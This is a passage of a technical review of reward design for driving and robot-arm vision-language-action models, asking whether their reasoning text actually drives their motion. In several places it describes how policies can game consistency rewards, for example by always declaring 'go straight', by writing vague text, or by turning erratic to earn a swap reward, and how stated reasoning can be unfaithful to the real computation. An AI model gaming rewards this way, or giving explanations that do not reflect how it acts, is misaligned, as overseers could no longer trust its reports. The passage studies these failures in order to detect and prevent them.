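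Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 and reduced the displacement error to 1.92 metres, while the reasoning grade stayed at 4.5. The reasoning reward pulls the text toward an annotation of what the human driver did, and the consistency reward links the motion to the text. Together, the two rewards train the policy to imitate the driver indirectly, although neither compares its trajectory with the driver's.

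In one of the researchers' examples, involving a stop sign, the supervised model wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped partway and never resumed. After training with the consistency reward, the trajectory followed the whole sequence.

A car can do exactly what its text describes and still drive unsafely, for example by passing too close to a cyclist. Close encounters rose slightly when the consistency reward was added to the reasoning reward, and fell substantially only with the safety reward. The experiment didn't test the consistency reward alone, so it doesn't show whether that reward would help without a critic to keep the text close to the annotation.

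According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 keeps the same architecture and adds reinforcement learning to align its text with its actions. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists another model, Alpamayo 2 Super, and a framework for reinforcement learning in simulation.

### Checking one declared manoeuvre

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to drive near roadworks, where cones and barriers override the lane markings. Training used a consistency reward and no score for the reasoning or the trajectory. The model started as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. From three camera images and the car's recent path, it writes an explanation, declares one of five manoeuvres (straight, left, right, sharp left or sharp right), and then lists 15 waypoints in image coordinates, 0.4 seconds apart. Because the manoeuvre has its own field, the reward doesn't require a program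 to interpret free text.

The path's curvature determines which manoeuvre it represents. If **v**ᵢ is the step from one waypoint to the next, the mean curvature is

$$\bar\kappa = \operatorname{mean}_i\left(\frac{\mathbf v_i \times \mathbf v_{i+1}}{|\mathbf v_i|\,|\mathbf v_{i+1}|}\right)$$

Each term is the sine of the angle between two successive steps, positive for a right turn and negative for a left turn. A path counts as straight if the mean of these terms is between −0.03 and 0.03, and as steering if the mean is outside that range. It counts as steering sharply if the mean's absolute value is 0.08 or more.

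The reward is the product of two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The format score is 1 if the explanation, manoeuvre and path appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The consistency score is 1 if the declared manoeuvre matches the path, 0.5 if only the sharpness differs, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that cones block the left side of the road and the human driver steered right. The model generates four well-formatted responses:

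| Declared manoeuvre | Turn at each waypoint | Mean curvature | Manoeuvre according to the path | Reward | Weight if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer right | 3° right | 0.052 | Steer right | 1 | 0.34 |
| Sharp steer right | 3° right | 0.052 | Steer right | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Steer right | 0.5° right | 0.009 | Go straight | 0 | 0.12 |
| Steer left | 3° left | −0.052 | Steer left | 1 | 0.34 |

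The weights follow the formula used in *Alpamayo-R1* and by Jiang and colleagues. The last response steers into the cones and earns as much as the first, because the reward doesn't depend on the human driver's path. The explanation doesn't affect the reward either. A response could give a nonexistent bus as the reason for steering right, or even give reasons for steering left, and still earn 1 if its declared manoeuvre matches its path.

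Averaging the curvature also hides some manoeuvres. If a car swerves right around a cone and then returns to its original heading, the right and left turns cancel out. The path counts as going straight, so declaring "steer right" would earn 0.

### Better paths without a path reward

Reinforcement learning updated all the model's parameters, used groups of four responses and had no penalty for drift. The distances below are in pixels, and a collision means the planned path intersects an obstacle.

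| WorkDrive | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Declared manoeuvre matches path (%) | 80.2 | 100.0 |
| ADE, first 5 waypoints | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| ADE, first 10 waypoints | 3.52 | 3.64 |
| ADE, all 15 waypoints | 11.01 | 10.68 |
| Error at the last waypoint | 38.35 | 35.87 |
| Collisions (%) | 11.49 | 7.03 |

Consistency became perfect, and the error over the whole path fell by 3%. The error over the first ten waypoints rose slightly, so the improvement came from later in the path. Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with three other sets of annotations, and the full-path error and the collision rate fell each time. The overall improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though the reduction in error is small.

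The improvement in the paths is surprising because the reward includes no information about the right path. The most likely explanation is that the model was often better at choosing a manoeuvre than at drawing the path for it. In most mismatches before reinforcement learning, the model declared that it would steer but generated a straight path. If the declaration was usually right, bending the path to match it would bring the far waypoints closer to the human driver's. Comparing the declarations with the human driver's manoeuvres before and after training would test this explanation.

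Supervised training on the manoeuvre field reduced error more than the reward did. Adding written explanations to the training data reduced the full-path error from 12.10 to 11.87 pixels, adding the manoeuvre reduced it to 11.01, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 10.68. Naming the manoeuvre before drawing the path therefore accounts for more than half of the total improvement.

A policy can get a perfect score without driving well. Jiang and colleagues set the curvature thresholds so that about half of the training paths count as going straight. A policy that always generated "go straight" and a straight path would receive the full reward on every attempt. WorkDrive's lower errors suggest that it didn't learn this shortcut, perhaps because reinforcement learning was brief and started from a competent policy.

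### Which side moves

When text and motion disagree, training can change the motion to match the text or the text to match the motion. The mathematics of the reward shows how both happen at once. Let *m* be the declared manoeuvre and *q*(*m*) the probability that the generated motion agrees with it. For a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_m \pi(m \mid o)\,q(m)$$

and its gradient has two parts:

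$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_m q(m)\,\nabla\pi(m \mid o) + \sum_m \pi(m \mid o)\,\nabla q(m)$$

The first sum makes a declaration more probable if the motion already tends to match it, so the text changes to fit the motion. The second sum makes the motion more likely to match the declaration, whatever it is.

A policy might output "steer right" half the time and "go straight" the other half, while its path goes straight 90% of the time and curves right 10% of the time regardless of the text. Text and motion then agree in 50% of cases. If the policy stops outputting "steer right" and always outputs "go straight", agreement rises to 90% without any change in the driving. If it learns to follow its text instead, agreement rises to 100%. With the first change, the policy can still drive into cones blocking the road ahead while accurately describing its path.

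*Alpamayo-R1* and WorkDrive permit both solutions because the reward updates the text and the trajectory together. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the critic discourages changes that move the text away from the annotation. The reasoning grade stayed the same while the displacement error fell, which suggests that much of the adjustment was in the motion. WorkDrive has no reward that keeps its declarations accurate.

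*CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in driving models, raises a related concern about Alpamayo 1.5. It argues that a consistency reward ties the reasoning to typical motion and penalises correct reasoning about unusual situations. In the terms used here, the reasoning text moves too far toward the motions the model already tends to generate.

The first sum in the gradient also favours vague text, since a statement that fits many motions is easy to satisfy. "Slow down" fits both gentle and emergency braking, and "maintain speed and stay in lane" fits most ordinary driving. A check that sorts motion into a few broad categories doesn't measure whether the text was specific enough to guide the car. *Alpamayo-R1* gives no consistency reward to text without a recognisable decision, which rules out the vaguest statements, and the critic can lower the grade of a text that omits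 the reason for braking. In WorkDrive, "go straight" is the easiest declaration to satisfy when the policy's paths are mostly straight.

One way to keep the text from moving toward the motion is to apply the consistency reward only to the motion. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*, split each response into a declared manoeuvre *m* and a trajectory τ, and calculate a separate advantage for each. Leaving aside clipping, averaging and the drift penalty, the push on a response is

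$$A_1\,\nabla\log\pi(m \mid o) + A_2\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau \mid o, m)$$

*A*₁ depends only on whether the declared manoeuvre matches the human driver's. *A*₂ depends on the quality of the trajectory and its agreement with the declaration. An easily satisfied declaration can lead to a high *A*₂, but this doesn't directly make the declaration more probable. Some indirect influence remains because the same network generates both parts, so an update to one can affect the other.

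The results below are for a model with 2 billion parameters on Waymo's driving benchmark. The rater score reflects how human experts judged different trajectories, and higher is better.

| DriveMA training | Consistency (%) | Rater score | ADE over 5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 91.3 | 7.893 | 2.774 |
| Trajectory reward | 88.5 | 8.009 | 2.627 |
| Trajectory and consistency rewards | 98.8 | 8.052 | 2.674 |
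| All three rewards | 98.8 | 8.060 | 2.616 |
| All three rewards, one shared advantage | 96.0 | 7.978 | 2.660 |

Rewarding the trajectory alone improved the driving but lowered consistency. In *Alpamayo-R1*, rewarding reasoning alone improved the reasoning without a matching improvement in the driving. Adding the consistency reward raised agreement by more than ten points, but the rater score rose only slightly and the displacement error got a little worse. Separate advantages did better than a shared one on all three measures. They also leave less room for the text to change to match the motion, so the higher agreement more likely comes from trajectories that follow the declarations.

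### Training only the starting noise

A robot arm needs more precise instructions than "steer right". *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoRAct, a method for robot arms in which the text is mostly numbers. Before each chunk of eight commands, the policy writes how far the gripper should move, how much it should rotate, whether it should open or close, and where it should appear in the camera image afterwards. These numbers leave no room for vague wording, and a program can compare them directly with the motion.

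The movement reward adds up the errors in translation, rotation and gripper command. Let *M*ₖ(*A*) be the movement produced by the action chunk *A* and *m*ₖ the movement stated in the text:

$$R^{\text{mov}} = -\sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{\|M_k(A)-m_k\|}{\tau_k}$$

The constants τₖ put centimetres and degrees on a common scale, and the weights λₖ set the importance of each component.

The waypoint reward checks the expected result of the motion. A part of the model trained to predict images generates a picture of the scene after the action chunk. This part receives the current observation and the action but not the text, because otherwise it could place the gripper wherever the text stated. A detector then finds the gripper in the predicted picture. If it is *d* pixels from the stated position, the reward is

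$$R^{\text{vis}} = \exp(-d/\tau_u)$$

If τᵤ were 5 pixels, an error of 6 pixels would give a reward of 0.30 and an error of 0.5 pixels would give 0.90. The total reward is the movement reward plus a weighted waypoint reward.

CoRAct generates its actions by flow matching, so for a given image and text, the random starting noise determines the action chunk. This noise ordinarily comes from a fixed normal distribution centred on zero. Zhang and colleagues freeze the whole model and train only a small additional network that sets the distribution's mean and spread based on the observation and the text.

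As a simplified example, suppose the frozen generator turns a noise value ε into a forward movement of 2 + ε centimetres. With noise centred on zero, the average movement is 2 centimetres. If the text states 3 centimetres, training can move the centre of the noise to 1, which raises the average movement to 3 centimetres without changing the generator.

This arrangement also makes GRPO easier to apply. The algorithm requires the probability of each sample, which is hard to calculate for a finished action chunk but simple for a value drawn from a normal distribution. CoRAct samples groups of eight noise values.

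*Do What You Say* (2025) has the same goal but requires no further training. The policy writes its text, then generates several action sequences for it. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence, and a vision-language model picks the sequence whose outcome best matches the text. This method also keeps the text fixed and changes only the motion, but the robot needs a simulator and several samples at run time. CoRAct moves the selection into training, so the robot needs only one sample.

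The designs differ in which side the consistency reward can change:

| System | What the motion has to match | What the consistency reward trains | Side that can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1* | Decision found in the model's own text | Text and trajectory tokens | Both |
| WorkDrive | Manoeuvre declared by the model | Text, manoeuvre and path | Both |
| DriveMA | Manoeuvre declared by the model | Trajectory tokens | Motion, with indirect effects on the text |
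| CoRAct | Numbers from annotated text | Starting noise | Motion only |

Freezing the model prevents CoRAct's text from drifting toward its motion. It also limits what the reward can achieve, because the noise can only select among motions the frozen generator can produce.

### A target taken from the demonstration

During CoRAct's reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues supply annotated text that a program derives from the demonstration, so the reward doesn't compare the motion with text that the policy wrote. The stated movement is the demonstrated movement, and the stated waypoint is where the demonstrator's gripper appeared in the image.

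The movement reward penalises the distance between generated and demonstrated movement, so it is also an action-accuracy reward. The waypoint reward likewise resembles a path reward with a single point. Both train the policy to imitate the demonstration, which matches the annotated text by construction. Training never pairs the text "left" with an image in which the correct move is to the right, so the policy could learn to earn more reward from the image alone, without relying more on the text.

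The training improved agreement on every measure:

| Reward | Position error (cm) | Rotation error (°) | Gripper agreement (%) | Waypoint error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 | 0.534 | 69.8 | 6.0 |
| Movement only | 0.209 | 0.478 | 87.7 | 2.9 |
| Waypoint only | 0.232 | 0.494 | 85.2 | 2.7 |
| Both | 0.171 | 0.420 | 91.8 | 0.5 |

The waypoint reward alone improved gripper agreement by more than 15 points, although it contains no term for the gripper command. The two rewards overlap because they come from the same demonstrated motion. Zhang and colleagues call these measures reasoning–execution consistency, but don't make clear whether they compare the motion with the annotated text or with the policy's own text. If they used the annotations, the improvement is in accuracy as much as in consistency.

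Task success improved less. The VLABench results cover ten tasks with 50 trials each, and the results for RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, cover 17 tasks with 30 trials each.

| CoRAct version | VLABench success (%) | RoboCasa success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning text | 39.2 | 68.6 |
| Text, no consistency reward | 47.5 | 73.5 |
| Text and movement reward | 49.3 | 74.6 |
| Text and both rewards | 51.8 | 75.5 |

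The text raised the success rate by 8.3 points on VLABench and 4.9 on RoboCasa, about twice as much as the rewards, which raised it by 4.3 and 2.0. With around 500 trials per result, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain the gains from the rewards. The improvement in agreement between stated and generated motion is much clearer.

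On a real robot, CoRAct succeeded in 47 to 63% of trials across three tasks, compared with 27 to 57% for π0.5. These tests don't include CoRAct without the consistency rewards, so they can't show how much the rewards contributed.

### Following text from another model

A better test of whether text guides motion is to change the text. Zhang and colleagues did this to help CoRAct recover from failures, which rarely appear in its demonstrations. When the policy described an incorrect movement, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, corrected the text. The policy then generated its action from the correction, without further training.

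| Task success (%) | Policy's own text | Corrected text | Gain from correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a flower, no consistency reward | 24 | 52 | 28 |
| Inserting a flower, with consistency reward | 26 | 66 | 40 |
| Handling a chemistry tube, no consistency reward | 22 | 40 | 18 |
| Handling a chemistry tube, with consistency reward | 30 | 52 | 22 |

Corrections raised success by 18 to 40 points. This is good evidence that the policy follows text it didn't generate, since the corrections reach the robot only through the text. In DeepThinkVLA, however, Karnik and colleagues found that correcting false statements barely changed task success.

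The policy didn't need the consistency reward to benefit from corrected text, because it had already learned to use the text during supervised training. Without the reward, correcting the text more than doubled success on the flower task and nearly doubled it on the tube task. The gains were larger with the reward, by 12 points on one task and 4 on the other, but if each result comes from 50 trials, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

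The format of the text probably matters a great deal. In this test, the text contained only the next movement, which is almost a motor command. A correction such as "move 3 centimetres left" gives the action generator a specific movement to carry out, whereas a corrected explanation of why the flower had missed the vase would leave the policy far more to work out.

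## What each reward can and cannot enforce

CoRAct benefited from corrected text even without its consistency reward, so a policy can learn to use its text without a reward for doing so. A designer can work out before training whether a reward can make motion depend on text. An example robot with only two possible moves shows most of the difficulty.

### Three policies with the same success rate

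A bowl stands to the left or the right of a robot, equally often, and the robot has to reach toward it. Before it moves, it writes "left" or "right". Three policies handle this differently:

- Policy A writes the correct side in 90% of scenes, then moves to whichever side it wrote.
- Policy B chooses its move from the image, correctly in 90% of scenes, and writes a random side.
- Policy C also chooses its move from the image, correctly in 90% of scenes, and writes down its choice.

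| Policy | Success (%) | Text and motion agree (%) | Success after forcing the wrong word (%) | Success after forcing the correct word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

A success reward gives all three policies the same average score. A consistency reward gives policy B a lower score but can't distinguish A from C. If A and C misjudge the same scenes, they produce the same text and motion in every scene, so any score based on the image, text and motion of ordinary attempts is the same for both. A better judge or a larger dataset wouldn't help. To tell them apart, an engineer has to overwrite the text and see where the robot goes.

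Real policies probably fall in between. A policy that follows its text in 30% of scenes and the image in the rest would still succeed 63% of the time (70% of 90%) if someone forced the wrong word into its text.

Ordinary sampling sometimes provides part of the evidence that a policy's motion depends on its text. A policy samples its text at random, so the same image can lead to "left" in one attempt and "right" in the next. If the motion changes with the word each time, it must depend on the word, because the image stayed the same. Policies A and C look alike only because each always writes the same word for a given scene. High agreement is therefore much better evidence of dependence when the stated motion varies between attempts at one image. A consistency reward can remove this variation, because a policy can easily earn the reward by always declaring the same manoeuvre.

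### When a reward pushes on the text

The same problem appears in the mathematics of learning. For one observation *o*, policy-gradient training pushes on the text through the term

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid o)\big]$$

where *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward. Suppose that the average reward is the same number, r̄(*o*), whatever text the policy writes. Then

$$g = (\bar r(o)-b)\sum_z \pi(z\mid o)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid o) = (\bar r(o)-b)\,\nabla\sum_z\pi(z\mid o) = (\bar r(o)-b)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

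The middle step works because π∇log π equals ∇π. The probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.

With only two words, the push takes a simple form. Let *p* be the probability of writing "left", and let a single adjustable number (a logit) control it. The expected push on that number is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{left}}-\bar r_{\text{right}})$$

where the two averages are the rewards that follow each word. Take a scene with the bowl on the left and a variant of policy A that writes "left" with probability 0.9. The push is 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0), or 0.09, so training makes the correct word more likely. For policy B, both words lead to the same average reward and the push is zero. Policy C always writes the same word for a given scene, so *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and there is no push either.

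The result holds only if the reward does not depend on the text, either directly or through the motion, and the text comes from the current policy. Consistency rewards, format scores and critics' grades depend on the text on purpose. Even when both conditions are met, the result holds only on average. In a group of five responses, a false sentence can happen to precede a good motion and be reinforced. Such accidents cancel out over many groups, but in the meantime they change the text at random.

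GRPO calculates its baseline and standard deviation from the same group of responses it is scoring. The result still holds if the rewards are fully independent of the texts, because the advantages are then independent of them too. But it is exact only for the first update from each group. In later updates, the policy has already changed in response to those samples, which can leave a small bias in the text's gradient.

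The text can change even when its term in the gradient is zero, because the gradient also has a term for the motion, and in most of these models the same weights produce both. Training on motion may make the model's descriptions more accurate, for example by improving its estimate of where the bowl is, or it may make them worse. An improvement in the text after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward selected better text.

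Yin and colleagues argue that giving a whole trajectory one shared advantage selects more functional reasoning. According to the derivation, this happens only if some reasoning texts lead to more success than others from the same observation.

### When success creates pressure to use the text

Suppose a policy follows its text with probability λ and otherwise acts directly from the image. The text is right with probability *q*, and the direct path is right with probability *d*. The success rate is

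$$S = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)d$$

and its rates of change are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\lambda}=q-d,\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial q}=\lambda,\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial d}=1-\lambda$$

Following the text more often increases the success reward only if the text is more accurate than the direct path. In the three-policy example, both are right 90% of the time, so the success reward favors neither. If the direct path were right only 60% of the time, the reward would strongly favor following the text.

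The other two derivatives suggest that early habits can reinforce themselves. If a policy follows its text 10% of the time, making the text 10 points more accurate raises success by one point, while the same improvement to the direct path raises it by nine. Training will then mostly improve the direct path, which reduces the benefit of following the text. The model is crude because a real policy can combine text and image instead of choosing between them. If the two lead to different mistakes, even the less accurate one can be useful.

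The text can lead to better actions than the direct path from image to action if it carries information that the current image lacks, such as notes from earlier steps, a measurement from a tool or a correction from an operator. It can also help by giving the model more computation. To put away "the block that doesn't fit the pattern", a model may need to compare several blocks in writing before picking one, because a single pass may not be enough. A model can reach for a visible bowl without the extra information or computation.

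*CORA* (2026) offers limited evidence from models that answer questions about images. Adding a consistency reward improved the accuracy reward more on PuzzleVQA than on SAT. The paper attributes this to PuzzleVQA's greater reliance on intermediate reasoning, but two datasets are too few to establish the pattern.

### Evidence from language models

Stronger evidence comes from text-only tasks, where the question corresponds to the image and a model can answer directly from it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 40 tasks, including geometry and matrix manipulation, with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

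They measured how much the answer relied on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each token and forcing the model to answer. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* of *T* reasoning tokens. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

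JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. CIR is zero if the answer is as probable after the first word of reasoning as after the last. A second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also has the question. A program first removes the stated answer from the reasoning.

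CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those tasks the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Accuracy could still improve. On matrix manipulation, for example, the model could learn shortcuts while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Yu and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model did about as well without reasoning, averaging roughly 5 points higher. On tasks where either measure was high, it did about 18 points better with reasoning. We would expect this pattern if rewarding correct answers pushes the model to use reasoning only where it helps.

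Tasks with higher CIR before training tended to have higher CIR afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.40). On eight tasks where CIR had collapsed, after supervised training on 64 reasoning passages from a stronger model, CIR rose to about 0.4 during reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without the supervised examples. Accuracy also ended higher.

A robot's cold start may not have the same effect. Yu and colleagues trained on the reasoning passages but left out the answers, so supervised training did not directly teach the model to go from question to answer. Robot developers usually train on text and actions together, which also lets the model learn to go directly from image to action. Motor commands also depend on fine visual detail that the text omits, so a robot policy may be more likely than a language model to keep using this direct path.

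### Defining dependence and consistency

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a driving planner's text as functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy arrived at its action. Its "mechanistic faithfulness" is a strict form of causal dependence.

Their planner writes a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification for the next move (*z*₂) and a pair of labels for speed and direction (*z*₃). It then generates 24 waypoints (*a*). In a fully faithful policy, these would form a chain in which each step depends only on the one before:

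$$o \rightarrow z_1 \rightarrow z_2 \rightarrow z_3 \rightarrow a$$

$$\pi(z,a\mid o)=p(z_1\mid o)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)\,p(z_3\mid z_2)\,p(a\mid z_3)$$

The definition of dependence imagines an experimenter who replaces step *z*ₖ with some other text *z*′ and lets the policy continue. The notation do(·) marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. With *K* steps of reasoning, the policy is mechanistically faithful if every such replacement gives

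$$P\big(a \mid o,\ z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},\ \mathrm{do}(z_k\leftarrow z')\big)=\sum_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K} P(z_{k+1},\dots,z_K \mid z')\;P(a \mid z_K)$$

The left side describes what the policy does after the replacement, when it can still use the image and the earlier text. The right side describes what it would do if only the replacement and later steps mattered. If an experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the trajectory has to turn right, even if the image shows that the car should stay in its lane.

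Behavioural consistency requires no experiment. Let *R*(*u*, *v*) be 1 if *v* fits *u* and 0 otherwise. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs: description against image, justification against description, labels against justification, waypoints against labels, and waypoints against justification. The consistency of the whole response τ is the product

$$F(\tau)=\prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

so a single mismatch reduces it to zero. This is a broader test than checking whether the final decision matches the motion. A car that brakes after writing that it will brake can still fail if the pedestrian it mentions doesn't exist.

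Their proposition is that dependence implies consistency. If a policy is mechanistically faithful and *R* always judges correctly, the expected value of *F* is 1. This is because each step comes from the one before it, so neighbouring steps fit together. The waypoints depend on the justification only through the labels, so that pair fits too. Every factor in the product is therefore 1.

However, the proof assumes that each step follows sensibly from the last. A policy that always moves right after writing "left", and left after writing "right", depends entirely on its text but never agrees with it. Policy A's motion also depends entirely on its text, but the text names the wrong side in 10% of scenes, so a check against the image would fail in those scenes. Dependence implies consistency only if the policy also perceives the scene correctly and acts on the ordinary meaning of its words. A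 failed check can therefore reveal an error without showing that the policy bypassed its text.

The converse is false because policies like C have text and motion that agree perfectly, although the motion never depends on the text. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can produce a fully consistent explanation while computing its action in another way.

Changing the image doesn't show whether a policy's motion depends on its reasoning. In their example, a car changes lanes to avoid a fallen tree. They argue that if the reasoning is faithful, the car should continue straight once the tree is removed. But a driving version of policy C would also pass this test, since its text and its motion both respond to the image. The test does show that the policy responds to the tree, which is valuable, but testing whether the motion depends on the reasoning requires changing the text while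 keeping the tree in place.

### The cost of a strict chain

The strict chain requires each step to contain everything the next one needs, which is unrealistic for motion. The planner's labels offer eight options for speed and twelve for direction, or at most 96 combinations. From one of these, the policy would have to generate 24 waypoints with three numbers each. A car following another vehicle on a straight road could have the same labels as one doing so on a bend, so a strictly faithful policy would have to generate the same range of trajectories for both.

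Foutter and colleagues call the assumption strong. They adopt it partly because it lets them check each link of the chain separately. Their actual planner has access to the image throughout.

A more practical requirement is for the text to settle the choice of manoeuvre while the image supplies the details. If *M*(*a*) is the manoeuvre that a trajectory represents, the condition becomes

$$p(M(a)\mid do(z),\,o)=p(M(a)\mid z)$$

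A car whose text is "keep lane" could then use the camera to follow a bend, but it couldn't turn off at a junction. Policy A meets this condition and policy C doesn't.

Even this weaker condition isn't always desirable. If a child steps into the road after the policy has written "maintain speed", the car should still brake. Policy A fails every time someone forces the wrong word, whereas policy C still succeeds 90% of the time. The direct path makes the text less reliable as an explanation but protects the robot from errors in the text.

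### The four rewards compared

The systems from earlier sections differ in what their rewards score, which parameters those rewards can change, and whether the text is present when the robot moves. The consistency reward has two rows because *Alpamayo-R1* and CoRAct apply it to different parts of the model.

| Reward and system | What the reward scores | Parameters it changes | Does the text reach the motor output in use? | What it leaves unconstrained |
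|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path (ThinkAct) | Eight planned points in the image | Reasoning model | Indirectly, through a plan vector | Content of the text; whether the action model follows the plan |
| Action accuracy (RoboAlign) | Motor tokens up to the first error | Whole backbone | Apparently not | Content of the text; how the new action head uses the backbone |
| Success (DeepThinkVLA) | Completion of the task | Whole policy | Yes, alongside the image | Content of the text; whether the motion depends on it |
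| Consistency (*Alpamayo-R1*) | Match between the written decision and the trajectory tokens | Backbone that generates both | Yes, through internal states that also carry the image | Whether text or motion changes to produce the match; the action expert's own trajectory |
| Consistency (CoRAct) | Match between the motion and annotated text | Small network that sets the starting noise | Yes, alongside the image | What the robot does when text and image conflict |

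The path and action-accuracy rewards are not applied to the part of the system that moves the robot. Huang and colleagues train ThinkAct's action model with an imitation loss, which does not push the model to rely on the plan rather than the image when both predict the demonstrated action. The policy that Kim and colleagues build with RoboAlign apparently generates no text when it runs, so its motion can't depend on generated text.

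A success reward scores the finished motion, so it can train a policy to rely on its reasoning text if the text helps. This effect seems weak on LIBERO, since masking DeepThinkVLA's text lowers its score by only half a point. Yin and colleagues describe their causal analysis as functional rather than mechanistic.

*Alpamayo-R1* scores text and trajectories that the policy generates itself, but its reward still can't separate the driving equivalents of policies A and C. CoRAct's reward can't either, because text and image never conflict during its training. Zhang and colleagues also changed how the text is produced in their real-robot tests to save time. Separate output layers predict the joint movements and the waypoint, and fixed rules assemble these numbers into the text that guides the action.

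### Making the text harder to ignore

The most obvious remedy is to hide the image from the action module, which blocks the direct path, but the text would leave out a great deal of visual detail. One of the 729 stock phrases that Zawalski and colleagues used for movement can carry at most 9.5 bits, while a single OpenVLA command, with seven tokens and 256 options for each, can carry up to 56. Longer text with coordinates would narrow the gap but take longer to generate, and any error in the coordinates would become an error in the motion.

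Designers can instead leave the image visible and hide the task instruction. If the image shows a cup and a bowl, the action module has to get the target from the text, but it can still use the image to place the gripper. *R³* resembles this arrangement because its controller acts on a short instruction that the reasoning model writes. The motion therefore depends on the final instruction, but the model could still write that instruction without using the reasoning before it.

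Another option is to replace the text with a format better suited to geometry. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is poorly suited to conveying the precise structure that control requires. Their policy reasons in continuous vectors, and they leave out separate inputs for each action chunk that could bypass those vectors. They also train the vectors so that a second copy of the model, a slowly updated average of the first, can use them to predict the right action. On a benchmark that moves objects to new positions, success averaged 39.3%, compared with 26.8% for π0.5. But people can't read the vectors, and the action model still receives the observation, which leaves some direct path from observation to action.

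Rewards can also target dependence itself. Yu and colleagues added CIR to the reward for correct answers, which raised both CIR and SR while accuracy stayed about the same. For driving, Foutter and colleagues define a reward that compares the policy's own text *z* with *K* texts taken from other manoeuvres, z̃₁ to z̃ₖ:

$$r_{\text{swap}}=\tanh\left(\alpha\left[p(\hat a\mid o,z)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(\hat a\mid o,\tilde z_k)\right]\right)$$

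Here *â* is the trajectory the policy generated, *p* is its average probability per waypoint, and α is 10. Policy A would score close to 1, because swapping the word makes its original motion impossible. Policy C would score 0, because its motion is equally probable with either word. They compared this reward with Pinocchio, their own critic, which scores the five consistency pairs.

The swap reward separates A from C, but it doesn't require the motion to follow the new text. A policy could earn it by becoming erratic whenever the text doesn't fit the image. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that rewards for intermediate reasoning steps give more detailed feedback than outcome rewards but are easier to exploit if designers specify them badly.

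A stricter method would replace the text at random and reward the robot for carrying out the replacement. In the two-move example, policy A would earn the reward every time, and policies B and C only half the time. The robot could still use the image in full detail. But it would learn to carry out text that contradicts what the camera shows, so a designer would need to train the robot to make exceptions for cases such as a hand in the gripper's path.

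## Does training on motion improve the reasoning text?

Most developers reward good motion and hope that better reasoning comes with it, since the same parameters usually produce both. To check, researchers have to compare what a policy writes before and after training, either by reading it themselves or by having another model read it.

### Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning

NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with improvements in Alpamayo 1.5, including in reasoning quality, path accuracy and the alignment between the two. Foutter and colleagues examined whether these improvements go together. They gave 200 driving samples to two Alpamayo checkpoints, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. An annotator read both explanations next to the camera image and decided whether they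 differed in substance, which was better, and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which checkpoint's path was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

If the driving improved because the reasoning improved, the paths should have improved mainly where the explanations did. Sideways error came closest to this pattern, since it fell most reliably where the annotator preferred the newer explanation. But it also fell in many cases where neither explanation fitted the scene, and in some where the annotator preferred the older one. When the two explanations were similar, error along the road fell about equally whether or not they fitted the scene. The older checkpoint did better only in the group where the explanations differed and neither fitted the scene.

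The 200 samples fall into six groups, about 33 each on average, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Many paths improved without better reasoning, which is still surprising because Alpamayo's rewards also cover the reasoning and its agreement with the motion.

The two checkpoints may also differ in more than reinforcement learning. If the older one was the public Alpamayo 1, its backbone is Cosmos-Reason, while Alpamayo 1.5 uses the newer Cosmos-Reason2 (NVIDIA, 2026).

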